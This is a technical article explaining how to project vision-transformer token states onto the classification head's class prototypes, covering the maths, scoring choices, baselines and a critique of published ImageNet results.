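# Reading vision transformers in class embedding space: projecting internal states onto class prototypes

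## Vision transformers, class prototypes and the idea of the projection

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design for image classification. The network multiplies its final vector by a matrix with one learned row per class to get a score for each class. Class projection applies the same matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to see which classes they already resemble. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) developed this method for ViTs.

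### One image through ViT-B

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 (B for base size, 16 for the patch width in pixels) divides a 224 × 224 photograph of a zebra into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of length d = 768. (The two numbers match by coincidence. The larger ViT-L/16 maps the same 768 values to a vector of length 1,024.) The network then adds a learned position embedding to each vector, which would otherwise not encode where the patch was in the image. The resulting 196 vectors are the image tokens. The network also places a [CLS] token at the front, which starts from the same learned value for every image, so the full sequence has 197 vectors.

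It passes through 12 blocks, each of which consists of a self-attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Self-attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all by linear maps. The layer compares token i's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and gives token i the weighted sum of the values:

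$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x_i) = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Each layer of ViT-B runs 12 such heads in parallel, each with vectors of length $d_h = 64$, and maps their joined output back to length 768. The MLP then works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768.

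Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Write $x_i^b$ for the state of token i after block b, and X for all the tokens together. One block then does this:

$$x_i'^{\,b} = x_i^{b-1} + \mathrm{MHSA}^b(\mathrm{LN}(X^{b-1}))_i$$

$$x_i^b = x_i'^{\,b} + \mathrm{MLP}^b(\mathrm{LN}(x_i'^{\,b}))$$

MHSA is the multi-head self-attention just described. LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

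After block 12 the network applies a last layer normalization to the [CLS] token and discards the 196 image tokens. Call the normalized vector x. The classification head multiplies it by a matrix E and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(E \cdot x)$$

ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes, so E has 1,000 rows of length 768. The entries of E·x are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Vilas and colleagues use the letter E for the head, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues use it for the patch embedding at the network's input. Vilas and colleagues also leave layer normalization out of their equations.

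During pre-training, the original ViT's head has a hidden layer between the [CLS] token and the scores. For fine-tuning on the target dataset, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace that head with a single linear layer. The projection depends on this simpler head because a hidden layer would put the rows of the last matrix in a different space from the [CLS] token, so the two could not be compared directly.

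### What a row of the head is

The logit of class c is the dot product $e_c \cdot x$, where $e_c$ is the row of E for that class. It is large when x is long and points in the direction of $e_c$. Vilas and colleagues call the row a class prototype because they assume it encodes the pattern whose presence in the [CLS] token determines the probability of the class. The row for zebras, for example, is a learned detector that distinguishes zebras from the 999 other classes. The word "prototype" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a typical zebra or the average of all the zebras in the training set.

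The training rule makes the difference visible. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, one gradient step on an image with label y changes row c by

$$\Delta e_c = \eta \, (\mathbf{1}[c = y] - p_c)\, x$$

where η is the learning rate and the bracket equals 1 when c is the correct label and 0 otherwise. A zebra image adds some of its own [CLS] vector to the zebra row, and adds more the less confident the network was. Every other image subtracts some of its vector from the zebra row, in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gave to "zebra". So a horse that looks like a zebra leaves a large negative mark, and a teapot leaves almost none. Dosovitskiy and colleagues start fine-tuning with a head of zeros and use no weight decay, which means that under this loss each row ends up as nothing more than a weighted sum of [CLS] vectors, positive for the class and negative for whatever the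 network confused with it. An average over zebras would contain only the positive part.

The predictions also do not fully determine E. Adding the same vector u to all 1,000 rows moves every "prototype", but it changes every logit by the same amount, u·x, which softmax cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The ranking of classes for a single token is also unaffected, but comparisons of one class's raw score across tokens can change, since u·x differs from token to token.

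### Applying the head before the end

The observation on which the method rests is almost embarrassingly simple. Every state $x_i^b$, for every token and every block, has length d, and d is the length of the head's input. So one can compute

$$p_i^b = E \cdot x_i^b$$

for any of them and get one score per class, with no further training. (Despite the letter p, these are logits.) For the zebra photograph, the outputs of the 12 blocks alone supply 12 × 197 = 2,364 vectors, each of which now comes with a ranking of 1,000 classes.

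The multiplication is possible, but its result is not necessarily meaningful. A network could be modified to store class information in rotated coordinates throughout its middle blocks and rotate everything back just before the head. It would classify exactly as well as the original, but projecting its middle states onto the class prototypes would give noise.

The residual stream is the main reason to hope for better. Since each layer only adds to the sum, the final [CLS] state is the starting vector plus 24 layer outputs (one attention and one MLP output for each of 12 blocks). Multiplication by E is linear, so the logits before normalization split into the same 25 parts:

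$$E \cdot x_{cls}^{12} = E \cdot x_{cls}^{0} + \sum_{b=1}^{12} \left( E \cdot o_{attn}^{b} + E \cdot o_{mlp}^{b} \right)$$

The final layer normalization makes the decomposition slightly inexact, because its scale depends on the whole sum. Still, whatever block 5 adds to the [CLS] token along the zebra direction stays there unless a later layer cancels it. To rotate its coordinates between layers, a network would have to use capacity to erase and rewrite the residual stream.

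Projecting the [CLS] token at an early layer shows what the classifier would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use this projection in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tune a ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy images, apply the head to the [CLS] token at each layer, and record the first layer at which the correct class ranks first. On images with the corruption that a model was fine-tuned on, that layer is earlier than in the original model, more clearly for blur than for noise. They add that finding a mechanism behind the shift would take further work.

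### From words to image classes

The idea came from language models, which end in an unembedding matrix with one row per word or word fragment in the vocabulary. This matrix does the same job as E in a ViT. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the unembedding matrix to the intermediate states of GPT-2 and found that they often decode to sensible guesses at the next word, which later layers refine. The technique became known as the logit lens. The current definition, given in *MicroLens* (2026), also includes the model's final normalization. The laboratory page at Goethe University Frankfurt, where Vilas and Roig did their work, describes the vision method as an extension of the logit lens.

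A second line of work projected the network's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, multiplied the output weights of single MLP neurons in a 16-layer language model by the output embedding. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, but from layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. They call it naïve to assume that all layers share one embedding space, and suggest that the lower layers may not. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, later described a token as a changing distribution over the vocabulary, which each MLP layer updates by addition. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding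 Space* (2022) extended the projection to other parameters of the transformer.

The logit lens does not always work, even on language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that the same feature may be represented differently at different layers, and proposes training a small translator for each layer. The degree to which layers share a space therefore varies between models, and vision transformers add two further complications.

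Many language models use a single matrix for both input and output embedding, so a state starts and finishes in word space. A ViT starts from pixels and finishes in class labels, and Vilas and colleagues point out that its input and output maps are unrelated. An early image token therefore need not resemble any class prototype in E. The set of labels is also small. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the logit lens to image tokens inside a vision-language model, where tokens from a picture of a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. An ImageNet classifier has no class for "white". Its projection ranks the same 1,000 class names whatever a token contains, so some class always comes first, even for a patch of empty sky.

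The second complication, which is more serious, comes from training. A language model predicts the next word at every position, so training fits its unembedding to every token in the last layer. The usual ViT loss includes only the [CLS] token. *All Tokens Matter* (2021) writes out this loss and then proposes to supervise the image tokens too. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) stresses that a head trained with the usual loss has never had to classify an image token.

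In block 12, the [CLS] token attends to the image tokens as block 11 left them. Training therefore shapes those states according to what block 12 can extract through its key and value matrices, and E is applied only after further transformations. Block 12 also updates the image tokens, but these updates don't affect the output, so the loss gives no signal about them. If image tokens are readable anyway, a likely reason is that all tokens pass through the same weights. An MLP neuron that adds a zebra direction to the [CLS] token will also add it to any image token that activates the neuron. This makes it worth checking whether image tokens are readable, but doesn't guarantee that they are.

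Some classifiers have no such gap. A ViT can average its final image tokens and give the mean to the head, a design known as global average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from it, then traced the whole difference to the learning rate, and concluded that the two designs work about equally well. With average pooling over N image tokens, and provided that normalization comes before the averaging, the logit of a class is

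$$e_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_c \cdot x_i$$

so the projected score of each final image token, divided by N, is literally its share of the prediction. Even here training constrains only the mean. A few tokens could carry the whole class score while the rest hold something else.

Newer models often mix the designs. According to Schaffer and colleagues, the pre-trained classification head of DINOv2, a ViT that first learns without labels, takes the [CLS] token concatenated with the mean image token. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) uses the same kind of readout, and for SigLIP 2, which has no [CLS] token, it substitutes the output of an attention-pooling layer. Each row of such a head has length 2d, so a single token of length d fits only half of a row, and the dimensions alone no longer determine how to project it.

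### Reading a state and using it

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, separates techniques that observe a network from techniques that intervene in it. Class projection is an observational technique, so on its own it addresses what an observer can read from a state using E, which is a separate question from what the network uses to reach its prediction.

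The correct class can be readable from a token that the model doesn't use for its prediction. Vilas and colleagues can read it from many image tokens after the last block, but a [CLS] classifier discards those tokens. Setting all 196 of them to zero at that point would not change the prediction.

A transformer can classify optimally even when the tokens that show the object score lower on the correct class, on average, than the background tokens do. Schaffer and colleagues construct a one-block toy transformer with an adjustable constant α in its value matrix, which determines what a token passes on through attention. For every α above 0 and every α at or below −1, the [CLS] token computes the optimal classifier for their task, with identical logits. On average, the object tokens score higher on the correct class than the background tokens when α is positive, and lower when α is at or below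 −1. The difference shrinks toward zero as α goes to positive or negative infinity. With its single block and one-dimensional image content, the toy cannot predict which of these patterns a real ViT will show. But since all the versions produce the same logits, an observer could not distinguish them by accuracy or training loss.

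## How to project a token and score the result

The projection itself takes one forward pass and one matrix multiplication. Most of the care goes into a few decisions around that multiplication, because each of them can change which class comes out on top, and researchers do not all make them the same way. The steps, in order:

1. Choose the checkpoint, the block and the token. The architecture's name does not identify a checkpoint: Schaffer and colleagues analysed six that all go by ViT-B/16 but come from different training runs, and one of them behaved very differently from the rest. The block matters too. Vilas and colleagues report rates for image tokens in the last block, which get no training signal in a [CLS] classifier, while Schaffer and colleagues use the block before it by default.
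2. Run the image through the network and store the token's hidden state after the block's MLP has added its output. Software counts blocks in different ways. In a list that begins with the input embeddings, the output of block 5 has index 5, but in a list of blocks numbered from zero it has index 4.
3. Decide whether to apply the network's final layer normalization to the stored state.
4. Multiply by E, and decide whether to add the head's bias, a learned constant for each class.
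5. Turn the logits into a score for the correct class.
6. Repeat everything on a network with random weights, to see what the score looks like when there is nothing to read.

The formula that Vilas and colleagues give, E·x, includes no normalization or bias. The README for their released code, *Analyzing Vision Transformers in Class Embedding Space* (2023), lists the projection script, extractor.py, and seven model names, but no option for normalization or bias. Anyone comparing rates with theirs would first need to check the script. Schaffer and colleagues always apply the final normalization when the model has one.

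Both groups took most of their ViT classifiers from timm, a library of pre-trained vision models. For a [CLS] classifier from timm and one image with a known label, the steps come to a few lines:

```python
states = []
for block in model.blocks:
    block.register_forward_hook(lambda module, args, out: states.append(out))

model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    output = model(image)            # image has shape (1, 3, 224, 224)
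    z = model.norm(states[4])        # block 5, all 197 tokens
    logits = model.head(z)           # multiplies by E and adds the bias
    rank = (logits > logits[..., [label]]).sum(-1)
    r = 1 - rank / logits.shape[-1]
```

Projecting the [CLS] token after the last block has to reproduce the model's own prediction, so `model.head(model.norm(states[11]))[:, 0]` should equal `output` up to rounding. This is worth checking before anything else. If the two differ, the likely causes are a missing normalization, a repeated one, or a wrong block index.

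### Four scores for one token

An example network has two-dimensional states and four classes, whose prototypes are cat (2, 0), dog (1, 1), car (0, 2) and boat (−1, 1). One image token from a photograph of a dog has the state (0.5, 1). If we ignore normalization and bias for now, its logits are 1 for cat, 1.5 for dog, 2 for car and 0.5 for boat.

There are four common ways to score the correct class. The raw logit is simply 1.5. The softmax probability is 27.6%. The top-1 match is a yes or no, and here it is no, because car comes first. The identifiability score, which Vilas and colleagues adapted from earlier work on transformers, uses the whole ranking:

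$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}}{|C|}$$

Here |C| is the number of classes, and the rank is the number of classes with a higher logit than the correct one, so it starts at zero. Only car has a higher logit than dog, so r = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Vilas and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1. By their own formula the lowest value is 1/|C|, since even the last class has only |C| − 1 classes above it. That is 0.25 in the example and 0.001 for ImageNet. The difference is harmless, but starting the count at one instead of zero would not be. The top class would then score 0.999 on ImageNet, and the identifiability rate, which is the percentage of tokens with a score of exactly 1, would be zero for every network. (The rate is therefore just top-1 accuracy, calculated over tokens instead of images.)

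The four scores react differently to changes that have nothing to do with what the token resembles:

| Score for "dog" | Token (0.5, 1) | Token doubled to (1, 2) | Token (0.5, 1), with (2, 0) added to every prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Softmax probability | 27.6% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Top-1 match | no | no | no |
| Identifiability score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Doubling the token doubles every logit, so the order of the classes stays the same. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, which also double, so the distribution sharpens. Car rises from 45.5% to 64.4%, and dog loses probability even though its logit has gone up.

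Gao and colleagues plot the average softmax probability of the correct class at each layer of a ViT-B/16. Without normalization, any such plot of probability against depth can rise either because the [CLS] token turns towards the right prototype or because it gets longer. Their other measure, the first layer at which the correct class ranks first, depends only on the order of the classes. However, each model's average covers only the images that the model gets right at some layer, so the averages for a fine-tuned model and the original may cover different images.

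### Centring raw logits across classes

As the last column of the table shows, adding one vector u to every prototype changes only the raw logits. This becomes a problem when someone compares tokens by their raw logits.

Suppose the same photograph has a second token, (1, 0). With the original prototypes, its dog logit is 1 and the first token's is 1.5, so the first token looks more like a dog. Adding u = (2, 0) to every prototype raises all four logits of the first token by 1 and all four of the second by 2. The dog logits become 2.5 for the first token and 3 for the second, so the second now looks more like a dog. The network's predictions are the same for every image, but the patch with the higher dog logit has changed.

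Subtracting each token's mean logit over all classes removes the ambiguity:

$$\tilde{\ell}_c = \ell_c - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_k \ell_k = (e_c - \bar{e}) \cdot x$$

The second form, in which ē is the mean of all prototypes, holds when there is no bias. The first token's mean logit is 1.25, so its centred dog logit is 0.25. The second token's centred dog logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding u changes neither value.

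The choice of score still matters after centring. Softmax is also unaffected by u, but it ranks the tokens in the opposite order, giving dog a probability of 27.6% for the first and 23.7% for the second. The second token's high cat logit takes probability away from dog, whereas a centred logit compares dog with the average class. Centred logits are also still linear in the token, so unlike probabilities, they can be split into the contributions of individual layers.

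How much centring changes the scores depends on how the head was trained. In the cross-entropy update, the factors 1[c = y] − p_c sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over all classes, so plain gradient descent never moves the mean prototype. If the head starts from zeros, like the original ViT's in fine-tuning, the mean prototype stays at zero and centring does nothing. The updates no longer sum to zero with an optimizer that rescales each weight separately, such as Adam, or with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The quickest way to check whether centring matters is to compare the length of the average row of E with that of a typical row.

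Schaffer and colleagues score a patch by the raw logit of the true class, without centring. They considered vector length because the true class has mostly negative logits in some of their models, and a negative logit becomes more negative as the token gets longer. In a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization (an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss), the true-class logit averages −10.07 on tokens that show the object and −8.33 on background tokens, a gap that longer object tokens could produce on their own.

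To test this, they computed the cosine similarity between token and prototype, which divides out both lengths, for this model and three others. The share of images in which the object outscored the background changed by at most two percentage points. The normalized tokens also had nearly equal lengths, 10.99 for the object and 10.77 for the background in the same ViT-B/16. This rules out length as the explanation, but not a component common to all prototypes, because adding u to every prototype changes cosine similarities too. Centred logits would show whether those object tokens score low on the true class in particular or on every class.

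### What the final normalization changes

Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of a state's entries, γ and β the learned scale and shift of the final layer normalization, and b the head's bias. The full logit of class c is then

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(\gamma \odot e_c)\cdot(x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) + e_c\cdot\beta + b_c$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, x̄ is the mean entry and **1** is a vector of ones.

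The classifier effectively matches a state against γ ⊙ e_c rather than e_c, so E·x gives full weight to coordinates that the classifier scales down. E·x also keeps the mean of the entries, which the classifier removes. Either difference can reorder the classes. Dividing by σ(x) can't reorder them by itself, because it affects all classes equally, but it puts long and short tokens on a common scale.

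In the example, with γ = (1, 1) and β = (0, 0), the token (0.5, 1) becomes (−1, 1). The logits are now −2 for cat, 0 for dog and 2 for both car and boat. Dog drops from second place to third, and its identifiability score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The doubled token (1, 2) also becomes (−1, 1), so the token's length no longer affects the logits. The example exaggerates the effect of normalization, because with only two entries, normalization keeps only which one is larger. In a ViT-B, subtracting the mean removes one direction out of 768, and an uneven γ probably changes the ranks more.

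Normalizing a state before projecting it gives the output the classifier would produce if it received that state in place of its usual input. Standard implementations include this step. MMPretrain, a library of vision models, normalizes the final feature map by default, but states from earlier blocks need to be normalized separately.

One final normalization is enough for a standard ViT because each layer normalizes only its own input, not the residual stream. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends the logit lens to a chess-playing network in which every layer normalizes the stream after adding to it. An intermediate state in such a network has not gone through the later layers' normalizations, and applying only the last one can't replace them all.

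Even in a standard ViT with a [CLS] classifier, training fits the final γ and β only to [CLS] tokens from the last block. Applying them to an image token, or to an early [CLS] token, assumes that these vectors have a similar make-up, which may not hold. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalizations before attention tend to separate [CLS] tokens from image tokens, and that giving each kind its own normalization weights separates them further. Those normalizations are different from the final one, but they show that the same weights can act quite differently on the two kinds of token.

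So it makes sense to compute the scores for image tokens both with and without the final normalization, and to distrust any finding that appears in only one set of scores.

### The bias, and heads that take two vectors

The bias adds the same constant to a class's logit for every token, so it has no effect on comparisons of one class across patches, but it can change the order of classes within a patch. In the example, again without normalization, a bias of 0.6 for dog raises its logit to 2.1, just ahead of car at 2, and the token now counts as identified. Doubling the token's vector gives dog 3.6 and car 4, so dog falls back to second place. With a bias, even the ranks depend on vector length. For very short states, the ranking approaches the order of the biases, whatever the patch contains.

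With the bias b included, the logits are what the classifier would output for the state. Schaffer and colleagues leave b out of their cosine similarities because removing it brings the scores closer to a pure match between state and prototype. The term e_c·β in the full formula is also the same for every token, and it remains as long as the normalization is applied.

DINOv2's double-length head, which takes the [CLS] token and the mean image token together, poses a related problem. Schaffer and colleagues put the image token they want to read in the [CLS] half and leave the mean in the other half. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the two halves of the head, z_i for the normalized image token and z̄ for the mean, the logits are

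$$E_1 z_i + E_2 \bar{z} + b$$

The second term is the same for every token in an image, so it acts as a bias that changes from image to image. Schaffer and colleagues compare one class's score across patches, which cancels this bias. It would be a much bigger problem for an identifiability rate, because if the mean token alone favours the correct class strongly enough, every patch ranks that class first, including patches of empty sky.

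As a check, new heads were trained on the [CLS] token alone, with the rest of each network frozen. The new heads came within one percentage point of the official heads' accuracy, and the share of images in which the object outscored the background changed by at most 5.1 points.

### Chance levels and the random network

If the ranking of classes is unrelated to the image, the correct class is equally likely to have any rank, so the identifiability rate at chance is 1/|C|. That is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1% for CIFAR-100's 100. When Vilas and colleagues blocked all attention between different image tokens in a ViT-B/32, the rate in the last block fell to 0.12%, which is essentially chance.

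The mean identifiability score has a very different baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{|C| + 1}{2|C|}$$

With 1,000 classes, random guessing gives a mean score of 0.5005, so a mean score of 0.55 is barely better than chance. An identifiability rate of 55%, however, is 550 times the chance rate of 0.1%.

These values also hold for a projection that returns the same ranking for every token, if the sample has the same number of images from each class. With an unbalanced sample, a fixed ranking can score above chance by placing common classes near the top. Vilas and colleagues avoid this by sampling five images per class.

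The paper also reports the percentage of images in which at least one image token ranks the correct class first. The chance baseline for this measure is harder to determine. A ViT-B/16 has 196 image tokens, and if their rankings were random and independent, 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶ = 17.8% of images would meet this criterion. But tokens from the same image are not independent, and if they all had the same random ranking, only 0.1% of images would meet it. The true baseline is between these two values, and measuring it is better than deriving it.

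The random network is useful for this. In the released code, leaving out the `-pretrained` flag runs the same analysis on random weights, and Vilas and colleagues mark the blocks in which the trained model scores higher. The comparison is misleading if the random network's head is initialized with zeros, because all classes then get the same logit. A sort would rank the classes by its tie-breaking rule, and the code above, which counts only strictly higher logits, would give every token a perfect score.

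A random network is a weak baseline because it has learned neither useful states nor useful prototypes. Another control keeps the trained network but shuffles the correct labels between images. This breaks only the link between image and label, and preserves the vector lengths, the biases and the similarity between tokens of one image.

### How 10% accuracy can go with 95% identifiability

*Lab Note*, a January 2026 blog post about early information in [CLS] tokens, uses Google's ViT-B/16 to repeat part of the 2023 analysis by Vilas and colleagues. It applies the final classifier to the [CLS] token at each layer and plots top-1 accuracy and the identifiability score. Its results broadly agree with theirs. At layer 5, accuracy is around 10% and identifiability about 95%.

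A mean score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 10% can describe the same rankings. With 1,000 classes, a mean score of 0.95 means that 50 other classes rank above the correct one on average. If the correct class comes first in 10% of images, about 56 others rank above it on average in the remaining 90%. That is still a high position among 1,000 classes, but the prediction is wrong. Relative to chance, the 10% accuracy is more impressive, because it is 100 times the chance level of 0.1%, while the score of 0.95 is less than twice the chance level of 0.5.

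The author concludes that the network rarely picks the right class at this layer but often ranks it in the top 5% of outputs. This is plausible but does not follow from the mean score. If the correct class ranked first in 10% of images and 56th in the rest, the mean would be the same, but the correct class would be in the top 50 for only those 10%. More probably, a minority of images with very poor ranks lowers the mean, and the correct class ranks better than 50th in a typical image.

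A mean score of 0.95 is compatible with almost any accuracy up to 95%. Accuracy is zero if the network always ranks the correct class 50th, and 95% if it ranks the correct class first in 95% of images and last in the rest.

A token can get a high score from coarse information alone. ImageNet has roughly 120 dog breed classes. Suppose a [CLS] token encodes that the image shows a dog but nothing about the breed, so that all the breeds rank above every other class, in random order among themselves. The correct breed then has an average rank of about 60 and an identifiability score of 0.94, while accuracy is below 1%. A rise in the mean score at an early block may therefore reflect the separation of dogs from vehicles while the breeds are still mixed together. Plotting accuracy and median rank alongside the mean score helps distinguish these cases.

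## What the tokens of ImageNet classifiers show, block by block

Vilas and colleagues applied the projection to seven networks. ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 (whose patches are twice as wide) and the 24-block ViT-L/16 are standard [CLS] classifiers. The other four differ in training data or design. One was trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. Another, MIIL, was pretrained on a version of ImageNet-21k (much larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet) with better labels. The "Refinement" network has an extra module that aligns the intermediate states of all tokens with the class space, and the GAP network averages its image tokens instead of using [CLS].

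The images come from ImageNet-S, a dataset that Gao, Li and colleagues made by outlining the objects in ImageNet photographs (*Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, 2021). They dropped classes that can't be outlined, such as "bookshop", which left 919. The outlines separate image tokens that show the object from those that show its surroundings (context tokens). Vilas and colleagues took five validation images per class, 4,595 in total. ViT-B/32 cuts each image into 49 patches, so its last block alone produces about 225,000 image tokens.

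The table gives their results for the last block. It has no image-level figures for the CIFAR-100 network, whose head has rows for a different set of classes.

| Network | Image tokens that rank the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
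| MIIL | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | – | – |

All of these rates are far above chance, so the head can extract class information from image tokens even though it was never applied to them in training. The 90.35% rate is less of an outlier than it looks, because a hundred classes are easier to tell apart than a thousand.

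The rates do not follow accuracy. Five of the six ImageNet networks have accuracies between 84% and 87%, but their rates range from 52% to 80%. Surprisingly, GAP has the lowest rate, even though it is the only network that uses the last image tokens for its prediction.

An earlier result suggests why. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the head of a ViT-B/16 to one last-layer patch position at a time. Averaged over positions, the head classified 75.75% of the ImageNet validation set correctly from a single patch, against 84.20% from [CLS]. They concluded that the last layer works like a learned pooling operation that spreads information from the whole image over every token. The image tokens receive this information too because they share weights with [CLS].

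A network with average pooling doesn't have to learn this. Training constrains only the mean of its tokens, so many of them can be wrong individually. That would explain both GAP's low rate and its first place in the column for "at least one" token. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

(Ghiasi and colleagues' 75.75% is also almost nine points above the 67.04% in the table for a network of the same name. The images differ, and the checkpoint or the treatment of normalization may differ as well.)

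### The rise over the blocks

In all seven networks, the mean identifiability score rises with depth for both image tokens and [CLS]. The scores of image tokens vary more around their mean than those of [CLS]. Some of this spread comes from what the patches show. Vilas and colleagues found that tokens on the object align with the correct class earlier and more strongly than context tokens. By the deeper blocks, both object and context tokens score high.

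The [CLS] token starts with no information about the image, so its first projection ranks the classes in the same order for every image. Each image token starts with information from its own patch, although a patch of 32 × 32 pixels may contain little that is specific to one class.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) follows only the [CLS] token through the layers of a ViT. For each place in the class ranking, it finds the layer after which the class in that place no longer changes. The places tend to settle in order, first before second and second before third. The agreement with a strict ordering is moderate but statistically significant.

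After the top class has settled, later blocks still reorder the classes ranked below it. An identifiability score can therefore keep improving on images that the network misclassifies. For example, the correct class may move from twentieth to third while the prediction stays the same.

### At least one token in nearly every image

The third column of the table shows that between 95% and 99% of images contain an image token that ranks the correct class first, although the classifiers are right on only 82% to 86%. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images retain information about the correct class in some of their tokens.

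ViT-B/32 misclassifies 18.29% of the images, but only 4.42% of images have no token that decodes to the correct class. Therefore, at least 13.87% of images are misclassified despite having a token that decodes to the correct class. These make up at least three quarters of the mistakes.

But the test is very lenient. The classifier makes one guess per image, while an image passes the test if any of its 49 tokens in ViT-B/32, or 196 in ViT-B/16, ranks the correct class first. The test also uses the correct label to find that token. If each token in a misclassified image had a 3% chance of ranking the correct class first, and the tokens were independent, at least one would succeed 78% of the time with 49 tokens and 99.7% of the time with 196. Tokens from one image are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but having many tokens still raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

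Someone without the label could not pick out the right token. In ViT-B/32, 39% of image tokens rank some wrong class first, or about 19 of the 49 tokens in an average image. Ghiasi and colleagues also report accuracy for the best single patch position, chosen once for the whole dataset. It is 80.16%, below the accuracy of [CLS]. I would guess that the increase from there to 97.45% for ViT-B/16 comes mostly from using the label to choose a new token for each image.

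 The two figures come from different image samples, so the size of that step is only approximate.

The [CLS] token also retains information about the correct class when its top prediction is wrong. In the same ViT-B/16, the correct class is among the [CLS] token's top five predictions for 97.16% of images, which is almost the same as the share of images with at least one token that predicts the correct class. So the image tokens may not hold any information about misclassified images that is missing from the classifier's other top predictions.

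Some of the answers counted as mistakes may also be correct, because 1,125 of the 12,419 validation images in ImageNet-S contain objects from more than one category. If a photograph of a spider and its web is labeled "spider", the answer "spider web" counts as wrong, while the tokens on the spider may well be decoded as "spider".

Vilas and colleagues find significantly higher percentages in the trained networks than in the same networks with random weights. The number of tokens therefore can't fully explain the percentages, and the readings depend on training.

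The random network can't show that tokens rank the correct class above plausible wrong ones, because it has no plausible wrong ones. A harder baseline would take the images the classifier gets right and measure the share with at least one token whose top class is the one [CLS] ranks second. If that share were also high, a single correct token in a misclassified image would mean very little.

### Cutting the attention between tokens

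To find out where the readings come from, Vilas and colleagues first set the attention weights between different image tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is practically chance. When they instead cut only the attention between the image tokens and [CLS], the rate did not change.

The second result means that image tokens don't copy their class from [CLS]. This is plausible, since Ghiasi and colleagues found something similar with a different experiment. They left [CLS] out of layers 1 to 11 of a ViT-B/16, then inserted the same [CLS] vector for every image before layer 12. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so the image tokens had built up most of the information the classifier needed without [CLS].

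The first result is harder to interpret because the intervention is much larger. If a token in ViT-B/32 spread its attention evenly over all 50 tokens, cutting the other 48 image tokens would remove 96% of the total weight, whereas cutting [CLS] would remove 2%. Vilas and colleagues don't mention rescaling the remaining weights. Without rescaling, every attention layer adds far less to the residual stream than it did in training, and the later layers receive states unlike any they were trained on.

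The drop to 0.12% could mean that a single patch does not contain enough information to identify a class, as Vilas and colleagues conclude, or that the network had stopped working. Rescaling the remaining weights, or cutting attention only from a certain block onwards, would help to separate these explanations. Image tokens in this network, which was trained with attention, probably do depend on one another for their class readings, but a network trained without attention might learn to get more out of a single patch.

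Neither experiment measures the classifier's output, so they show what produces the alignment between image tokens and class prototypes, but not how that alignment affects the prediction. The same is true of the token-removal experiment below.

### Removing the object or its surroundings

In the other intervention, Vilas and colleagues removed either the object tokens or the context tokens from the input of ViT-B/32, after the network added the position embeddings. They then measured the rate among the remaining tokens.

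| Tokens measured | Whole image | Other group removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 71.91% | 44.70% | 27.21 points |
| Context tokens | 56.24% | 38.68% | 17.56 points |

The object tokens and the tokens around them each do worse without the other group. At first sight, the object tokens depend on the surrounding tokens more than the reverse, which would be surprising.

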